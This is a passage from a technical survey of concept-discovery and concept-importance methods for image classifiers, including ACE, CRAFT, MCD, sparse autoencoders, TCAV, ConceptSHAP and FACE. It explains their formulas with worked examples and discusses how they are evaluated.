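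### One problem with different constraints

*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023), a later paper by Fel and others, describes ACE, ICE and CRAFT as the same two steps, extracting concepts and scoring their importance. It treats extraction as dictionary learning, which means approximating many vectors by combining vectors from a limited set, called the dictionary. W is the dictionary, and U contains the amount of each dictionary entry used to approximate each vector.

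K-means, like NMF, fits the formula A ≈ UW. Each row of U contains a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so each point is approximated by its cluster centre. For the segment of fur and grass, k-means gives the row (1, 0, 0), with the 1 in the column for fur. NMF allows any non-negative amounts in the row. Subspace concepts also fit the formula if several rows of W together form one concept.

| Method | One row of A | Constraint on U | A concept in W |
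|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | A padded segment | A single 1 in each row | A cluster centre |
| ICE | One position in an image | No negative entries | A direction |
| CRAFT | A square crop | No negative entries | A direction |
| MCD | One position in an image | Amounts of either sign | A subspace |
| HU-MCD | A masked segment | Amounts of either sign | A subspace |

*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) concludes that the methods for extracting concepts without supervision "only differ in their constraints". This is true of the grouping step, but the formula takes A as given, so it leaves out how a method cuts up the images and which clusters ACE filters out afterwards. Two methods with identical constraints can therefore find different concepts, for example because CRAFT uses crops and ICE uses positions.

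All these methods look for concepts that reconstruct the activations well, and the reconstruction error depends most on large, common variations. Leaving out a weak pattern adds little to the error, so a small dictionary can omit it even if the classifier's last layers respond to it strongly.

### Sparse autoencoders

A much larger dictionary has room for more patterns, and sparse autoencoders learn one with a small neural network. An encoder turns a list of activations z into a longer list f(z), and a decoder tries to rebuild z from it:

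f(z) = ReLU(W_encᵀ z)

SAE(z) = W_decᵀ f(z)

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Researchers call each entry of f(z) a latent, and the corresponding row of W_dec is the concept's direction. In dictionary learning terms, f(z) is a row of U and W_dec is W. According to *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026), the list of latents is usually from 2 to over 100 times as long as the list of activations.

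With so many latents, the network could rebuild z in countless ways, so training adds a penalty that keeps most latents at zero:

loss = ‖z − SAE(z)‖² + λ · (sum of the entries of f(z))

A larger λ leaves fewer latents active for each input, which is meant to make each latent respond to one recognisable thing. Training requires many images, usually from all classes together, but after that a single pass through the encoder gives the concepts in a new image.

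Choi and Lim (2025), in *ConceptScope*, used a sparse autoencoder to look for biases in image datasets. They took activations from CLIP, a large network trained to match images with text, which divides each image into a grid of 16 by 16 patches. The autoencoder expanded each patch's 1,024 activations to 32,768 latents. They trained it on ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. They then dropped latents that never became strongly active, as well as latents with high average activation, which they considered too common to interpret. This left 3,103 latents, about a tenth of the total. Dropping the common latents could remove a trace that most images share, such as the effect of a widely used compression setting.

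ConceptScope then sorts the concepts of each class. It masks the region where a concept is active and measures how far CLIP's match between the image and the class name falls. It also keeps only that region and measures how much of the match remains. For one image of the class "freight car", masking the concept "freight train" lowered the match from 0.25 to 0.20, and keeping only that region raised it to 0.27. The alignment score is the average of two ratios, here 0.25/0.20 and 0.27/0.25, or about 1.17. Concepts with high scores are "target" concepts, which define the class. The rest, such as railway tracks and graffiti for freight cars, are "context". Context concepts that are unusually strong in the class count as "bias".

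This sorting would probably fail for a pattern that covers a whole image, such as a sepia tint. Keeping only the tinted region would leave the image unchanged, so that ratio would be 1. Masking the region would leave a blank image, which should match the class name less well than the photograph does, so the other ratio would exceed 1. The tint would therefore score above 1. Target concepts average 1.01 and context concepts 0.87, so ConceptScope would likely list the tint as part of what defines the class.

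ConceptScope also describes the images as CLIP represents them, and Choi and Lim say they aim to characterise datasets rather than explain a model's behaviour. With ConceptScope, the engineer with the X-rays might find that hospital tags are common in one class, but she couldn't tell whether her network uses them. To find out, she would need to train an autoencoder on her own network's activations and test how each latent affects the class score.

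### Are outlined objects too coarse?

Choi and Lim argue that HU-MCD typically finds coarse objects and backgrounds but handles textures, colours and subtypes of objects poorly. They say that for aircraft, HU-MCD identifies concepts such as "airplane", "airplane tail" and "sky", while their own autoencoder separates commercial aeroplanes, military aircraft and jets, and distinguishes landing from flying.

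The evidence for this criticism is thin, consisting only of these examples in one paragraph of an appendix. Choi and Lim tested their concepts against image captions from two language models, but not against HU-MCD. For each labelled attribute, they chose the latent that best predicted it and measured its F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The latents averaged 0.83 for objects but only 0.57 for textures. The captions scored lower on textures, at 0.38 and 0.40, but this hardly shows that autoencoders have solved the problem attributed to HU-MCD.

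Choi and Lim's charge that HU-MCD's concepts are coarse is still plausible. SAM outlines things, and a colour or texture often has the same outline as the object it belongs to. HU-MCD also finds only about as many concepts for a class as there are segments in one image, whereas ConceptScope draws on 3,103 for the whole dataset. Part of the difference in detail may therefore come from the number of concepts, which Grobrügge and colleagues could increase. "Coarse" is also too sweeping, because HU-MCD found the hands holding the frogs. Its relevance scores do relate concepts to a class, contrary to Choi and Lim's further complaint that it has no formal way to do so, but they don't label a concept as a bias.

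Work from 2026 both uses and questions sparse autoencoders for vision. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) uses an autoencoder to extract concepts from CLIP's image encoder and builds a new classifier on them, arguing that concepts proposed in advance by people or language models may miss variations in the data. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) and *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) both examine how interpretable the latents are. The linear representation hypothesis, which most methods here assume, is that networks represent concepts as directions. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) uses sparse coding to look for more consistent concepts, finding the amount of each concept in an input by optimisation instead of with a trained encoder.

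### Turning a concept back into pictures

A cluster centre, a direction and a subspace are all lists of numbers, so each method needs pictures to represent them. Ghorbani and colleagues show a few segments drawn at random from those that ACE kept, with the photographs they came from. CRAFT shows the crops with the largest entries in the concept's column of U. Random examples give a better idea of the concept's usual range than these crops, which show its extremes and may be clearer but less typical.

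CRAFT also produces a heatmap for each concept, showing where it appears in a photograph. This requires differentiating the amounts in U, which come from solving an optimisation problem and have no simple formula. Fel and colleagues therefore use implicit differentiation, which calculates how the solution would shift if the activations changed slightly. They can then trace the effect back to the pixels.

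MCD maps concepts by splitting the activation vector at each position into one part per concept and using the length of each part as that concept's strength there. It then enlarges this coarse grid to the size of the image and represents each concept by the images with the highest peaks. Grobrügge and colleagues found the resulting regions blocky and ambiguous. HU-MCD shows the whole SAM segments with the strongest activation. However, their sharp outlines come from SAM and don't show which property of the segment the classifier responded to.

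ConceptScope adds a name to each latent by selecting the five images that activate it most, darkening everything outside the active patches, and asking GPT-4o, a language model that accepts images, for the shared concept in two or three words. Naming all 3,103 latents cost about $7. To check the names, Choi and Lim gave the same pictures to a second model, LLaVA-NeXT. The two models' descriptions were usually similar, averaging 0.75 on a scale where identical descriptions score 1. For one latent, GPT-4o answered "knitted fringe" and LLaVA-NeXT answered "textured". Such agreement shows that both models find a common theme in the pictures, but not that the theme activated the latent, since five photographs of beaches may also share a soft background that neither model mentions.

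A concept can also be illustrated with an artificial image instead of pictures from the dataset. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) does this with MACO, a form of feature visualisation, which generates an image by adjusting its pixels until it strongly activates the concept. The image isn't limited to the objects that happen to accompany the concept in photographs, but a person still has to recognise what it shows.

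## Scoring how much a concept matters

A concept can be common in images of a class without affecting the class logit. Asphalt appears in almost every photograph of a police van, so ACE finds it easily, but Ghorbani and colleagues report that it matters little to the network's decision, unlike the lettering on the van. To identify the concepts that matter, ACE needs a measure of importance that links activation patterns to the logit. It uses the TCAV score, but Ghorbani and colleagues note that any other measure of concept importance could replace it.

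### TCAV

TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) represents a concept as a direction in the activations of one layer. To find this direction, an analyst runs examples of the concept and a set of random images through the network, then trains a linear classifier to separate their activations at that layer. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the unit vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the concept's examples. In ACE, these examples are the segments of one cluster.

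TCAV then measures how the logit responds when an image's activations move slightly in that direction. Let f(x) be the activations of image x at the chosen layer, h the rest of the network up to the logit of the class, and v the CAV. The sensitivity is the directional derivative

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

The gradient ∇h gives how fast the logit changes with each activation. The dot product multiplies each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of v and adds the results. With a gradient of (0.2, 0.6) and a CAV of (−0.71, 0.71), S is about 0.28, so a step of 0.1 along the CAV would raise the logit by about 0.028.

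The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which S is positive:

TCAV score = (number of class images with S(x) > 0) / (number of class images)

A score of 1 for "striped" and "zebra" means that a small step towards "striped" would raise the zebra logit for every zebra image.

Any set of images, even a random one, produces a CAV. Kim and colleagues therefore train the CAV repeatedly, typically 500 times with different random images, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. The scores can also be compared with those of random CAVs. When Vielhaben and colleagues ran ACE, they dropped concepts that did not differ significantly from random input samples. Kim and colleagues' test caught an error in one layer, where "dotted" had a high score for the zebra class. Among the CAVs that passed, "striped" was consistently the most important.

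A concept can pass the test without being important. Suppose the scores from 500 runs average 0.52, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The t-statistic is 0.02 / (0.1/√500) ≈ 4.5, which is highly significant, although the concept raises the logit for just over half of the images. A score near 0 also passes, because the test is two-sided. Such a score means the concept consistently counts against the class.

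### What sign-counting hides

If a class has four images with derivatives of 0.01, 0.02, 0.01 and −0.5, its TCAV score is 0.75 because three of the four are positive. This suggests that the concept favours the class. But the mean derivative is −0.115, because the concept counts strongly against one image and hardly helps the others. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their score uses only the sign of each derivative, and say that one could use a measure that includes the size. Counting signs does prevent one extreme image from dominating the result.

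Counting only the signs of the derivatives gives almost no information at the last layer before the logits. Many networks only average the activations there and multiply them by fixed weights, so the gradient, and therefore S, is the same for every image. The TCAV score must then be 0 or 1, and directions with derivatives of 0.001 and 10 both score 1. ACE uses an earlier layer, where the gradient varies between images.

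A derivative also describes only a small step, which can hide how concepts work together. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with the XOR function, which gives 1 if exactly one of two concepts is present and 0 otherwise. It equals c₁ + c₂ − 2c₁c₂, so its derivative with respect to c₁ is 1 − 2c₂. Among the images of class 1, the derivative is +1 for those that contain only c₁ and −1 for those that contain only c₂. If the two kinds are equally common, the TCAV score for c₁ is 0.5, which the t-test treats as no influence, although nobody could predict the class without knowing c₁. Few photographs have labels that follow XOR, but milder interactions are plausible. For example, a tyre may count towards "police van" only if there is also a van.

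TCAV scores each concept separately, so it can't show that the list of concepts is incomplete. Yeh and colleagues point out that ten concepts may all have high scores and still be far from sufficient to explain the predictions. One experiment by Kim and colleagues comes close to detecting a missing concept. They altered images of noise and photographs of other things until the network classified them as zebras. The changes to the photographs were too small to see. The distribution of "striped" scores for these images differed from the usual one for zebras, which suggests that something other than stripes had raised the zebra logit. But this comparison needs a set of normal images, and if a shortcut is present in nearly all the training images of a class, the usual distribution already includes its effect.

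### Computing CAVs faster

Repeated training takes a lot of computation. At 500 runs per concept, the 25 clusters that ACE forms for one class would require training 12,500 linear classifiers. Each classifier may also have many inputs. The last convolutional layer of ResNet50 produces 100,352 activations per image, and some recent networks produce over a million.

Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025), in *FastCAV*, replace the classifier with a difference of averages:

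v ∝ (mean of the concept's activations) − (mean of all activations, concept and random together)

They then scale v to length 1. In the earlier example of cow photographs, the four segments left in the fur cluster average (1.5, 8.75). If four random images average (5.5, 4.75), the overall mean is (3.5, 6.75), and subtracting it from the fur average gives (−2, 2). Scaling gives (−0.71, 0.71), the CAV used in the example above.

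FastCAV was 46.4 times faster on average than training the classifiers, and up to 63.6 times faster. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove that it finds the same direction as Fisher's linear discriminant, a standard linear classifier, if both sets of activations follow normal distributions, contribute equally and vary by the same amount in every direction. They call these assumptions strong, and real activations are unlikely to meet them exactly, so they also compared the two approaches in experiments. FastCAV led to similar conclusions in TCAV and ACE. It changes only the way of computing the CAV, so TCAV scores still ignore the size of the derivatives and the rest of the concept set.

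### Adding error bars with U-ACE

An importance score can be unreliable because the classifier barely represents the concept, or because the concept hardly appears in the images used for the explanation. *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware* (Piratla, Heo and colleagues, 2023) presents U-ACE, a method that takes this into account. A person supplies a list of concept names, and CLIP, the network that matches images with text, estimates how well each name fits each image. U-ACE therefore doesn't discover concepts, and despite its name it is not a version of ACE.

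U-ACE writes CLIP's match between image and name as cos θ. It then looks for the direction in the classifier's own activations that best reproduces CLIP's matches across all the images, and writes the quality of that fit as cos α. The estimated amount of the concept in the image, m, and its margin of error, s, are

m = cos θ · cos α

s = sin θ · sin α

Suppose CLIP's match is 0.8. If the classifier represents the concept well, with cos α = 0.9, the estimate is 0.72 ± 0.26. If it represents the concept poorly, with cos α = 0.2, the estimate is 0.16 ± 0.59.

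U-ACE then fits a linear regression that predicts the logit from the estimated amounts, and the regression weights are the importance scores. It assumes in advance that each weight is close to zero, and makes this assumption stronger for concepts with larger errors. In a simplified model, where the output is the dot product of the input with a vector w, the importance of concept k is approximately

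(u_k · w) / (u_k · u_k + λσ_k²)

where u_k is the concept's average direction, σ_k² is the noise in that direction, and λ controls how strongly noise reduces the score. For a concept with u_k = w and length 1, the importance is 1 without noise but only 0.2 if λσ_k² = 4.

Ordinary regression lacks this correction. In the same model, Piratla and colleagues show that when a list contains one relevant concept and many irrelevant ones, the probability that ordinary regression ranks the relevant concept highest falls exponentially as the list gets longer.

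They also analyse a list of only irrelevant concepts, which is closer to the problem of a hidden shortcut. Ordinary regression gives these concepts clearly non-zero scores, and U-ACE reduces the error. Suppose the engineer with the arthritis network lists "bone spur" and "narrow joint", but not the hospital tag. If U-ACE scores both near zero, she has reason to suspect that something is missing from her list, though she can't tell what from the scores. If the network represents bone spurs well and they often occur together with the tag, U-ACE could still attribute the tag's effect to them.

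### Masking concepts with Sobol indices

CRAFT measures importance by making larger changes. It can reduce the amount of any concept in an image's mixture, rebuild the activations and let the rest of the network compute a new logit. It multiplies the amount of each concept i by a random number Mᵢ between 0 and 1, called a mask, and repeats this many times. The total Sobol index of concept i is

Sᵢ = E[ Var(Y | all masks except Mᵢ) ] / Var(Y)

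where Y is the new logit. The numerator holds the other masks fixed, measures how much Y varies as Mᵢ changes, and averages this over many settings of the other masks. The denominator is the variance of Y when all the masks change.

If Y = 3M₁ + 2M₂ and the masks are uniform and independent, the two concepts contribute variances of 9/12 and 4/12. Their indices are 9/13 and 4/13, or about 0.69 and 0.31. If instead Y = M₁M₂, so that each concept has an effect only when the other is present, both have an index of 4/7, or about 0.57. These indices add up to more than 1 because each includes the whole interaction. The XOR concepts would also have high indices if CRAFT separated them.

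A variance has no sign, so Y = 3M₁ − 2M₂ gives the same indices as Y = 3M₁ + 2M₂. An analyst therefore needs another measurement to tell whether a concept counts for or against the class.

The indices also divide up only the variation that the concepts in the factorisation cause. If a pattern that CRAFT missed added another 100 to the original logit, the indices in the example would still be 0.69 and 0.31. Comparing the original logit with the one computed from the rebuilt activations could reveal the missing contribution.

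### Completeness and ConceptSHAP

Yeh and colleagues evaluate the whole set of concepts by testing how well it can replace the activations. They take the activations of each part of an image and calculate their dot product with each concept's direction. They set values below a threshold to zero, because a part's exact degree of dissimilarity from a concept has no clear meaning, and rescale the rest. A small network g then tries to turn these concept scores back into activations, from which the original classifier's remaining layers predict the class. The completeness of the set is

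η = (A_concepts − A_random) / (A_classifier − A_random)

Here A_concepts is the best accuracy that any g can achieve from the concept scores, A_classifier is the accuracy of the original network, and A_random is the accuracy of guessing. In an experiment on photographs of 50 kinds of animal, the original network was 90% accurate, and guessing would be 2% accurate. If the best g were 72% accurate, completeness would be (0.72 − 0.02)/(0.90 − 0.02), or about 0.80.

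This measure correctly handles a class that is the XOR of two concepts. Each concept alone predicts the class no better than guessing, so its completeness is 0, but together their completeness is 1.

Yeh and colleagues also use completeness to discover concepts, by searching for directions that maximise it. Their method favours concepts that differ from one another and whose example patches are alike. They tested it on artificial images with up to 15 shapes, of which only five affected the labels. Participants identified all five from the patches that the method returned, compared with an average of 3.0 when ACE was applied to patches and 2.75 when it was applied to superpixels. On the animal photographs, the method found a grass texture that mattered for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. It can therefore find visible backgrounds, but its preference for similar patches assumes that a concept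 occupies particular parts of an image.

ConceptSHAP divides the completeness of a set among its concepts using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint result. For a set of m concepts, the score of concept i is

sᵢ = Σ [ (m − |S| − 1)! |S|! / m! ] · [ η(S ∪ {i}) − η(S) ]

The sum covers every group S of the other concepts, including the empty group, and |S| is the number of concepts in S. If we add the concepts one at a time, the score is the average increase in completeness from adding concept i, taken over every possible order.

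Suppose fur alone has a completeness of 0.6, grass alone 0.5, and both together 0.8. Fur adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes after grass, so it scores the average, 0.45. Grass adds 0.5 or 0.2 and scores 0.35. The scores add up to 0.8, the completeness of the pair. In the XOR example, each concept scores 0.5. Exact scores quickly become impractical to compute as the number of concepts grows. The 53 concepts that Yeh and colleagues found for the animal photographs form about 9 quadrillion subsets.

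A concept with a higher ConceptSHAP score can also have a smaller effect when added to an input. Yeh and colleagues applied their method to a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative. One negative concept contained direct attacks such as "awful", and another contained milder complaints. Adding passages typical of the direct attacks to the end of reviews lowered the average prediction from 0.516 to 0.103, while adding milder complaints lowered it only to 0.364. But the milder concept had the higher ConceptSHAP score, 0.306 against 0.280. Yeh and colleagues suggest that the milder concept helps identify weakly negative reviews that the other misses. ConceptSHAP measures how much a concept helps recover the labels across a dataset, which may differ from how much it can change one prediction.

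Low completeness shows that the concept set lacks something. If completeness is high but people can't make sense of the concepts, the network may be relying on concepts that are hard to explain, according to Yeh and colleagues. A visually imperceptible shortcut might look like this.

A set of clear concepts can have high completeness and still omit the feature the network relies on. Suppose the arthritis network relies entirely on the hospital tag, and every X-ray with the tag also shows bone damage. A concept set containing only bone damage could be fully complete, because g can learn to produce the tag's activations whenever it receives a high score for damage. Completeness measures how well predictions match the correct labels, so it can't distinguish reliance on the tag from reliance on the damage. An analyst would need X-rays in which the tag and the damage occur separately to tell which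 one the network uses.

### Splitting a logit into exact parts

MCD divides the logit itself, which requires a layer followed only by averaging and multiplication by fixed weights. An image's averaged activations φ are the sum of one part for each concept subspace and one for the remainder, which lies perpendicular to all the concepts. Multiplying each part by the class weights w gives

φ · w = φ¹ · w + φ² · w + … + φⁿ · w + φ^⊥ · w

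where φ^⊥ is the part in the remainder. The left side is the logit without its bias, a constant that doesn't depend on the image.

Suppose the activations are (3, 1, 2), the weights are (1, 2, 0.5), and the first two axes are concepts. The concepts contribute 3 × 1 = 3 and 1 × 2 = 2 to the logit, and the remainder contributes 2 × 0.5 = 1, for a total of 6. If MCD had found only these two concepts, its explanation would still show that they leave a sixth of the logit unaccounted for. TCAV would give both concepts a score of 1, because both weights are positive, and would not measure the remainder.

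The split is exact, but it depends on which directions represent the concepts. Suppose the second concept is the direction (1, 1, 0) instead of the second axis. The same activations are now 2 × (1, 0, 0) + 1 × (1, 1, 0) + (0, 0, 2), and the concepts contribute 2 and 3 instead of 3 and 2. The remainder is still 1, because the two concepts still span the same plane.

Vielhaben and colleagues also define a completeness score for MCD, which uses only the class weights:

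η = 1 − |w^⊥|² / |w|²

where w^⊥ is the part of the weights in the remainder. In the example it is 1 − 0.25/5.25, or about 0.95, although the remainder supplies 17% of the logit. If the third activation were 20 instead of 2, the remainder would contribute 10 of a total of 15, and η would still be 0.95. It is therefore worth checking the remainder in individual images even when this score is high.

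The score is often far lower. The concept sets that Vielhaben and colleagues used to compare MCD with PCA reached only 0.5. In their police van example, the remainder was the only part that lowered the logit. How a network was trained also makes a large difference. Five concepts for the class "beach wagon" reached 0.89 in the original ResNet50, but only 0.49 in a ResNet50 trained with a newer procedure.

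MCD can also calculate each term at every position before averaging, which produces a heatmap for each concept and for the remainder. If the remainder were large and its heatmap concentrated in a small area, the analyst would have a region to inspect. If an unknown pattern affected the whole image equally, the remainder's heatmap would be flat, and the analyst would know how much was missing but have little idea what it was.

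### What reconstruction guarantees

Most discovery methods have no remainder term, but they do rebuild the activations with some error. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, show how this error limits what the concepts can miss. Unlike Yeh and colleagues, they ask how well the concepts recover the classifier's outputs, right or wrong, instead of the correct labels. They prove that

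MCE ≤ FE ≤ L · RE

RE, the reconstruction error, is the typical distance between the original activations and the rebuilt ones. FE, the fidelity error, is the typical difference between the original outputs and those computed from the rebuilt activations. MCE, the model completeness error, is the smallest error that any function, however complicated, can achieve when predicting the outputs from the concepts. L is the largest factor by which the classifier's remaining layers can magnify a difference in activations.

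For a single logit computed by fixed weights, L is the length of the weight vector. In the MCD example, L is √5.25, or about 2.29. Dropping the remainder changes the activations by 2, so the logit can change by at most 4.58. It changes by 1, from 6 to 5. Kůr and colleagues found a similar gap in a real ResNet-50, where the fidelity error before the final layer was about a quarter of the bound. The result hardly depended on the discovery method or on whether it used 5, 25 or 50 concepts. The error was well below the bound partly because the reconstruction errors lay mostly in directions that had little effect on the classifier's output.

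This finding is reassuring about patterns that a small dictionary leaves out, at least for an ordinary ImageNet classifier. However, the errors are averages over a dataset. If a missing shortcut changed the logit by 5 in 1% of the images and had no effect on the rest, the fidelity error would be only 0.5. The model completeness error has the same weakness as Yeh's score when concepts occur together, because a function of bone damage can predict the outputs of a network that uses the tag. Kůr and colleagues add that their guarantees do not establish what the concepts mean, so that must be evaluated separately.

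Whether a gap can show up depends on what each measure scores:

| Measure | What it scores | Can it reveal a missing concept? |
|---|---|---|
| TCAV, including with FastCAV | One direction, over a class's images | No |
| U-ACE | Each concept in a supplied list | Indirectly, if all scores are near zero |
| Total Sobol index | Each concept in a factorisation | No |
| Completeness | A whole set of concepts | Yes, unless the set can predict what is missing |
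| ConceptSHAP | Each concept's share of completeness | Only through the total |
| MCD's terms | Each subspace in one image, with a heatmap of its regions | Yes, through the remainder |

### Sensitivity and cause

A high TCAV score shows that the logit is sensitive to a direction in the activations, but it doesn't show that the named concept is the cause. The linear classifier behind a CAV can use anything that distinguishes the examples from the random images, including features the analyst didn't have in mind. When Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" CAV, the top three were pinstripes, presumably because executives wear suits. A high "CEO" score for some class might therefore reflect the fabric's pattern. In ACE, a cluster of lawn segments may share a soft focus as well as grass, and its CAV can include both.

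Relative CAVs are a partial remedy. To isolate stripes, Kim and colleagues train the linear classifier on striped images against dotted and meshed ones, instead of random images. Anything that all three textures share no longer helps to separate them. But the analyst has to choose the comparison images. For the lawn, she would need equally soft-focused segments without grass, which she would collect only if she already suspected that the focus mattered.

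Another test is to change the images. When Ghorbani and colleagues removed the five most important concepts from photographs, the network misclassified more than 80% of those it had classified correctly before. This confirms that the regions affect the network's classifications, not only that the logit is sensitive to small changes in activations. However, removing a region removes all its properties at once, so the test can't show whether the network relied on grass, for example, or on how sharply focused the grass was. The gap left in the image may also affect the network's output.

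A network's mistakes can provide independent evidence about a concept's score. Kim and colleagues studied a network that graded diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4, and found that a type of aneurysm typical of grade 2 had a fairly high TCAV score for grade 1. The network often graded mild (grade 1) cases as 2, as one would expect if it gave these aneurysms too much weight. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the network to give them less weight for grade 1.

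The best reply is Kim and colleagues' experiment with captions written into pictures, where accuracy on pictures without captions showed what each network used. For cabs, both this accuracy and the TCAV score for the cab's appearance stayed high in all four networks. For cucumbers, both this accuracy and the score for the cucumber's appearance rose as the captions in training became less reliable. TCAV therefore identified the right cause in these cases, but the experiment covered few classes and the experimenters supplied the concepts. They could check the answer only because they knew about the captions and could remove them.

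## How well the explanations hold up in tests

Most evaluations of concept discovery, unlike the caption experiment, use ordinary photographs, where nobody knows what the classifier relies on. Researchers therefore ask people whether they recognise the concepts, and separately check how the concepts relate to the classifier's output.

### What people recognise

Ghorbani and colleagues tested whether ACE's concepts were coherent by asking about 30 people to pick the one image in six that was conceptually different from the rest. Fifteen questions used ACE's concepts and fifteen used concepts that people had labelled by hand in an existing dataset. On average, participants answered 99% of the ACE questions and 97% of the hand-labelled ones correctly, compared with 17% expected from guessing. The gap is about a third of a question out of fifteen, and both scores are so near the maximum that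 the task can hardly distinguish good concepts from very good ones.

A second questionnaire tested whether people found the concepts meaningful. Thirty participants saw four segments of one concept beside four random segments from the same class. They chose the concept as the more meaningful set 95.6% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance, and then described it in one word. On average, about 56% gave the most common word or a synonym, and 77% gave one of the two most common. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". Both descriptions fit the same pictures, but they imply that the network detects different things.

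Grobrügge and colleagues set a harder task when they compared HU-MCD with ACE and MCD. Each of 41 participants saw an image with one region highlighted, next to five candidate concepts from the same class, and had to choose the concept the region belonged to. They also marked the candidates they recognised and described them in a word or two. Each person answered five questions per method, for 205 answers per method.

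| | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct matches | 70.24% | 42.93% | 31.22% |
| Recognisable concepts | 67.12% | 45.66% | 50.34% |
| Recognisable concepts with a description of their own | 61.03% | 37.83% | 38.43% |
| Similarity of descriptions, same concept | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Similarity of descriptions, different concepts | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

Participants recognised half of MCD's concepts but matched fewer than a third of its regions correctly. Grobrügge and colleagues attribute this to MCD's concepts for the same class looking alike. Participants' descriptions of different MCD concepts were almost as similar as their descriptions of the same concept, which supports this explanation.

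ACE's results of 99% in one study and 43% in the other are compatible because the studies used different tasks. People can solve an odd-one-out question by noticing what five of the six pictures have in common, but to match a region to a concept, they have to tell apart five concepts from a single class. ACE sometimes returns near-duplicate concepts, such as wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces. Deciding which of these a patch of sea belongs to is much harder than spotting a car wheel among five pictures of waves.

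Grobrügge and colleagues also explained a ResNet50 on ten classes, whereas Ghorbani and colleagues had explained Inception-V3 on 100. Grobrügge and colleagues were comparing their own method with its rivals, and they excluded anyone who scored below 20%, the chance level for choosing one of five options. This removes careless participants, but possibly also attentive ones whom the explanations confused, so all three accuracies may be slightly too high. HU-MCD's neat outlines may also have made its regions easier to recognise, regardless of how the classifier represents them.

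The purpose of recognising concepts is to understand what the classifier will do. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 125 people, using concepts from labelled datasets instead of discovered ones. Participants marked which concepts they saw in an image, and a formula turned their answers into scores for four classes. With eight concepts, the highest-scoring class matched the network's prediction 64.8% of the time. People who saw only example images of each class guessed the prediction correctly 60.0% of the time.

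Longer lists of concepts did not help. When the list grew from eight concepts to 32, participants recognised 56.8% of the concepts in an image, down from 71.7%, and the median time per image rose from 17 to 46 seconds. ACE's 25 clusters per class are therefore already a lot to take in.

### Removing and adding concepts

In concept deletion, researchers remove concepts from an image, starting with the most important, and record the classifier's accuracy after each step. In concept insertion, they start with a blank image and add the concepts in the same order. If the importance scores are right, accuracy should fall quickly during deletion and rise quickly during insertion.

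Ghorbani and colleagues ran both tests on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that ACE had not used, assigning each segment to the concept whose examples it most resembled. Removing the top five concepts caused the misclassifications described earlier, and adding only those five restored accuracy to about 80% of its original level. They also removed and added concepts in random and reverse order. This control was necessary because hiding large areas lowers accuracy regardless of what they show.

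Grobrügge and colleagues used 500 photographs from ten classes and plotted accuracy against the share of pixels hidden. HU-MCD did better than ACE and MCD in both tests, though its lead over MCD was smaller in the insertion test. ACE's insertion curve stayed close to random guessing.

That is far from the 80% that Ghorbani and colleagues reported. Part of the difference may come from the order of the concepts, because ACE ranks them once for a whole class, while HU-MCD ranks them separately for each image. What replaces the hidden pixels probably matters too, because an insertion test begins with almost everything hidden, and missingness bias should be strongest then. If the methods hid pixels in different ways, the gap between their curves partly reflects that difference.

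Grobrügge and colleagues also limited the test to concepts present in at least 75% of the images and left out segments that fitted the remainder better than any concept. A shortcut that appeared in half of the images, or that no concept captured, would therefore probably never affect the curves.

### Fitting concepts to the classifier's predictions

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) finds concepts that reconstruct the activations well, but it doesn't account for how reconstruction errors affect the classifier's output. Suppose one activation has a weight of 20 in the logit and another has a weight of 0.5. An error of 0.1 in the first shifts the logit by 2, while an error of 1 in the second shifts it by 0.5. NMF penalises the second error 100 times as much because it squares the errors and doesn't use the weights.

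Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, add a penalty for changing the predictions. Their method minimises

½ ‖A − UW‖² + λ · KL(p ‖ q), with U ≥ 0 and W ≥ 0

Here p is the list of class probabilities that the classifier computes from the original activations, q is the list it computes from the rebuilt ones, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(p ‖ q), is the sum of pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) over all classes, and is zero if the two lists are identical. If p is (0.9, 0.1) and q is (0.6, 0.4), the divergence is about 0.23, even though the predicted class stays the same.

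FACE otherwise resembles CRAFT. Both use square crops, 25 concepts per class and Sobol indices. To show what ordinary NMF can lose, Bhusal and colleagues took images that a ResNet-34 had classified correctly and replaced their activations with versions rebuilt from each method's concepts. The network recognised only 40% of the images in the class "train" with CRAFT's concepts, but all of them with FACE's.

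Their deletion test changes no pixels. It sets a concept's amounts in U to zero, rebuilds the activations and lets the rest of the network classify them. If Acc₀ is the accuracy before deletion and Acc_k the accuracy without the k most important of r concepts, the score is

deletion score = [ (Acc₀ − Acc₁) + (Acc₀ − Acc₂) + … + (Acc₀ − Acc_r) ] / (r + 1)

With 25 concepts, the deletion score cannot exceed 25/26, or about 0.96. On ten ImageNet classes, FACE scored 0.891, CRAFT 0.752, ACE 0.510 and ICE 0.484. On the insertion score, which is the average accuracy as the concepts are added back, FACE scored 0.969, CRAFT 0.932, ICE 0.908 and ACE 0.691. Bhusal and colleagues write that ACE did substantially worse than the NMF methods, but its ImageNet deletion score was slightly better than that of ICE, an NMF method.

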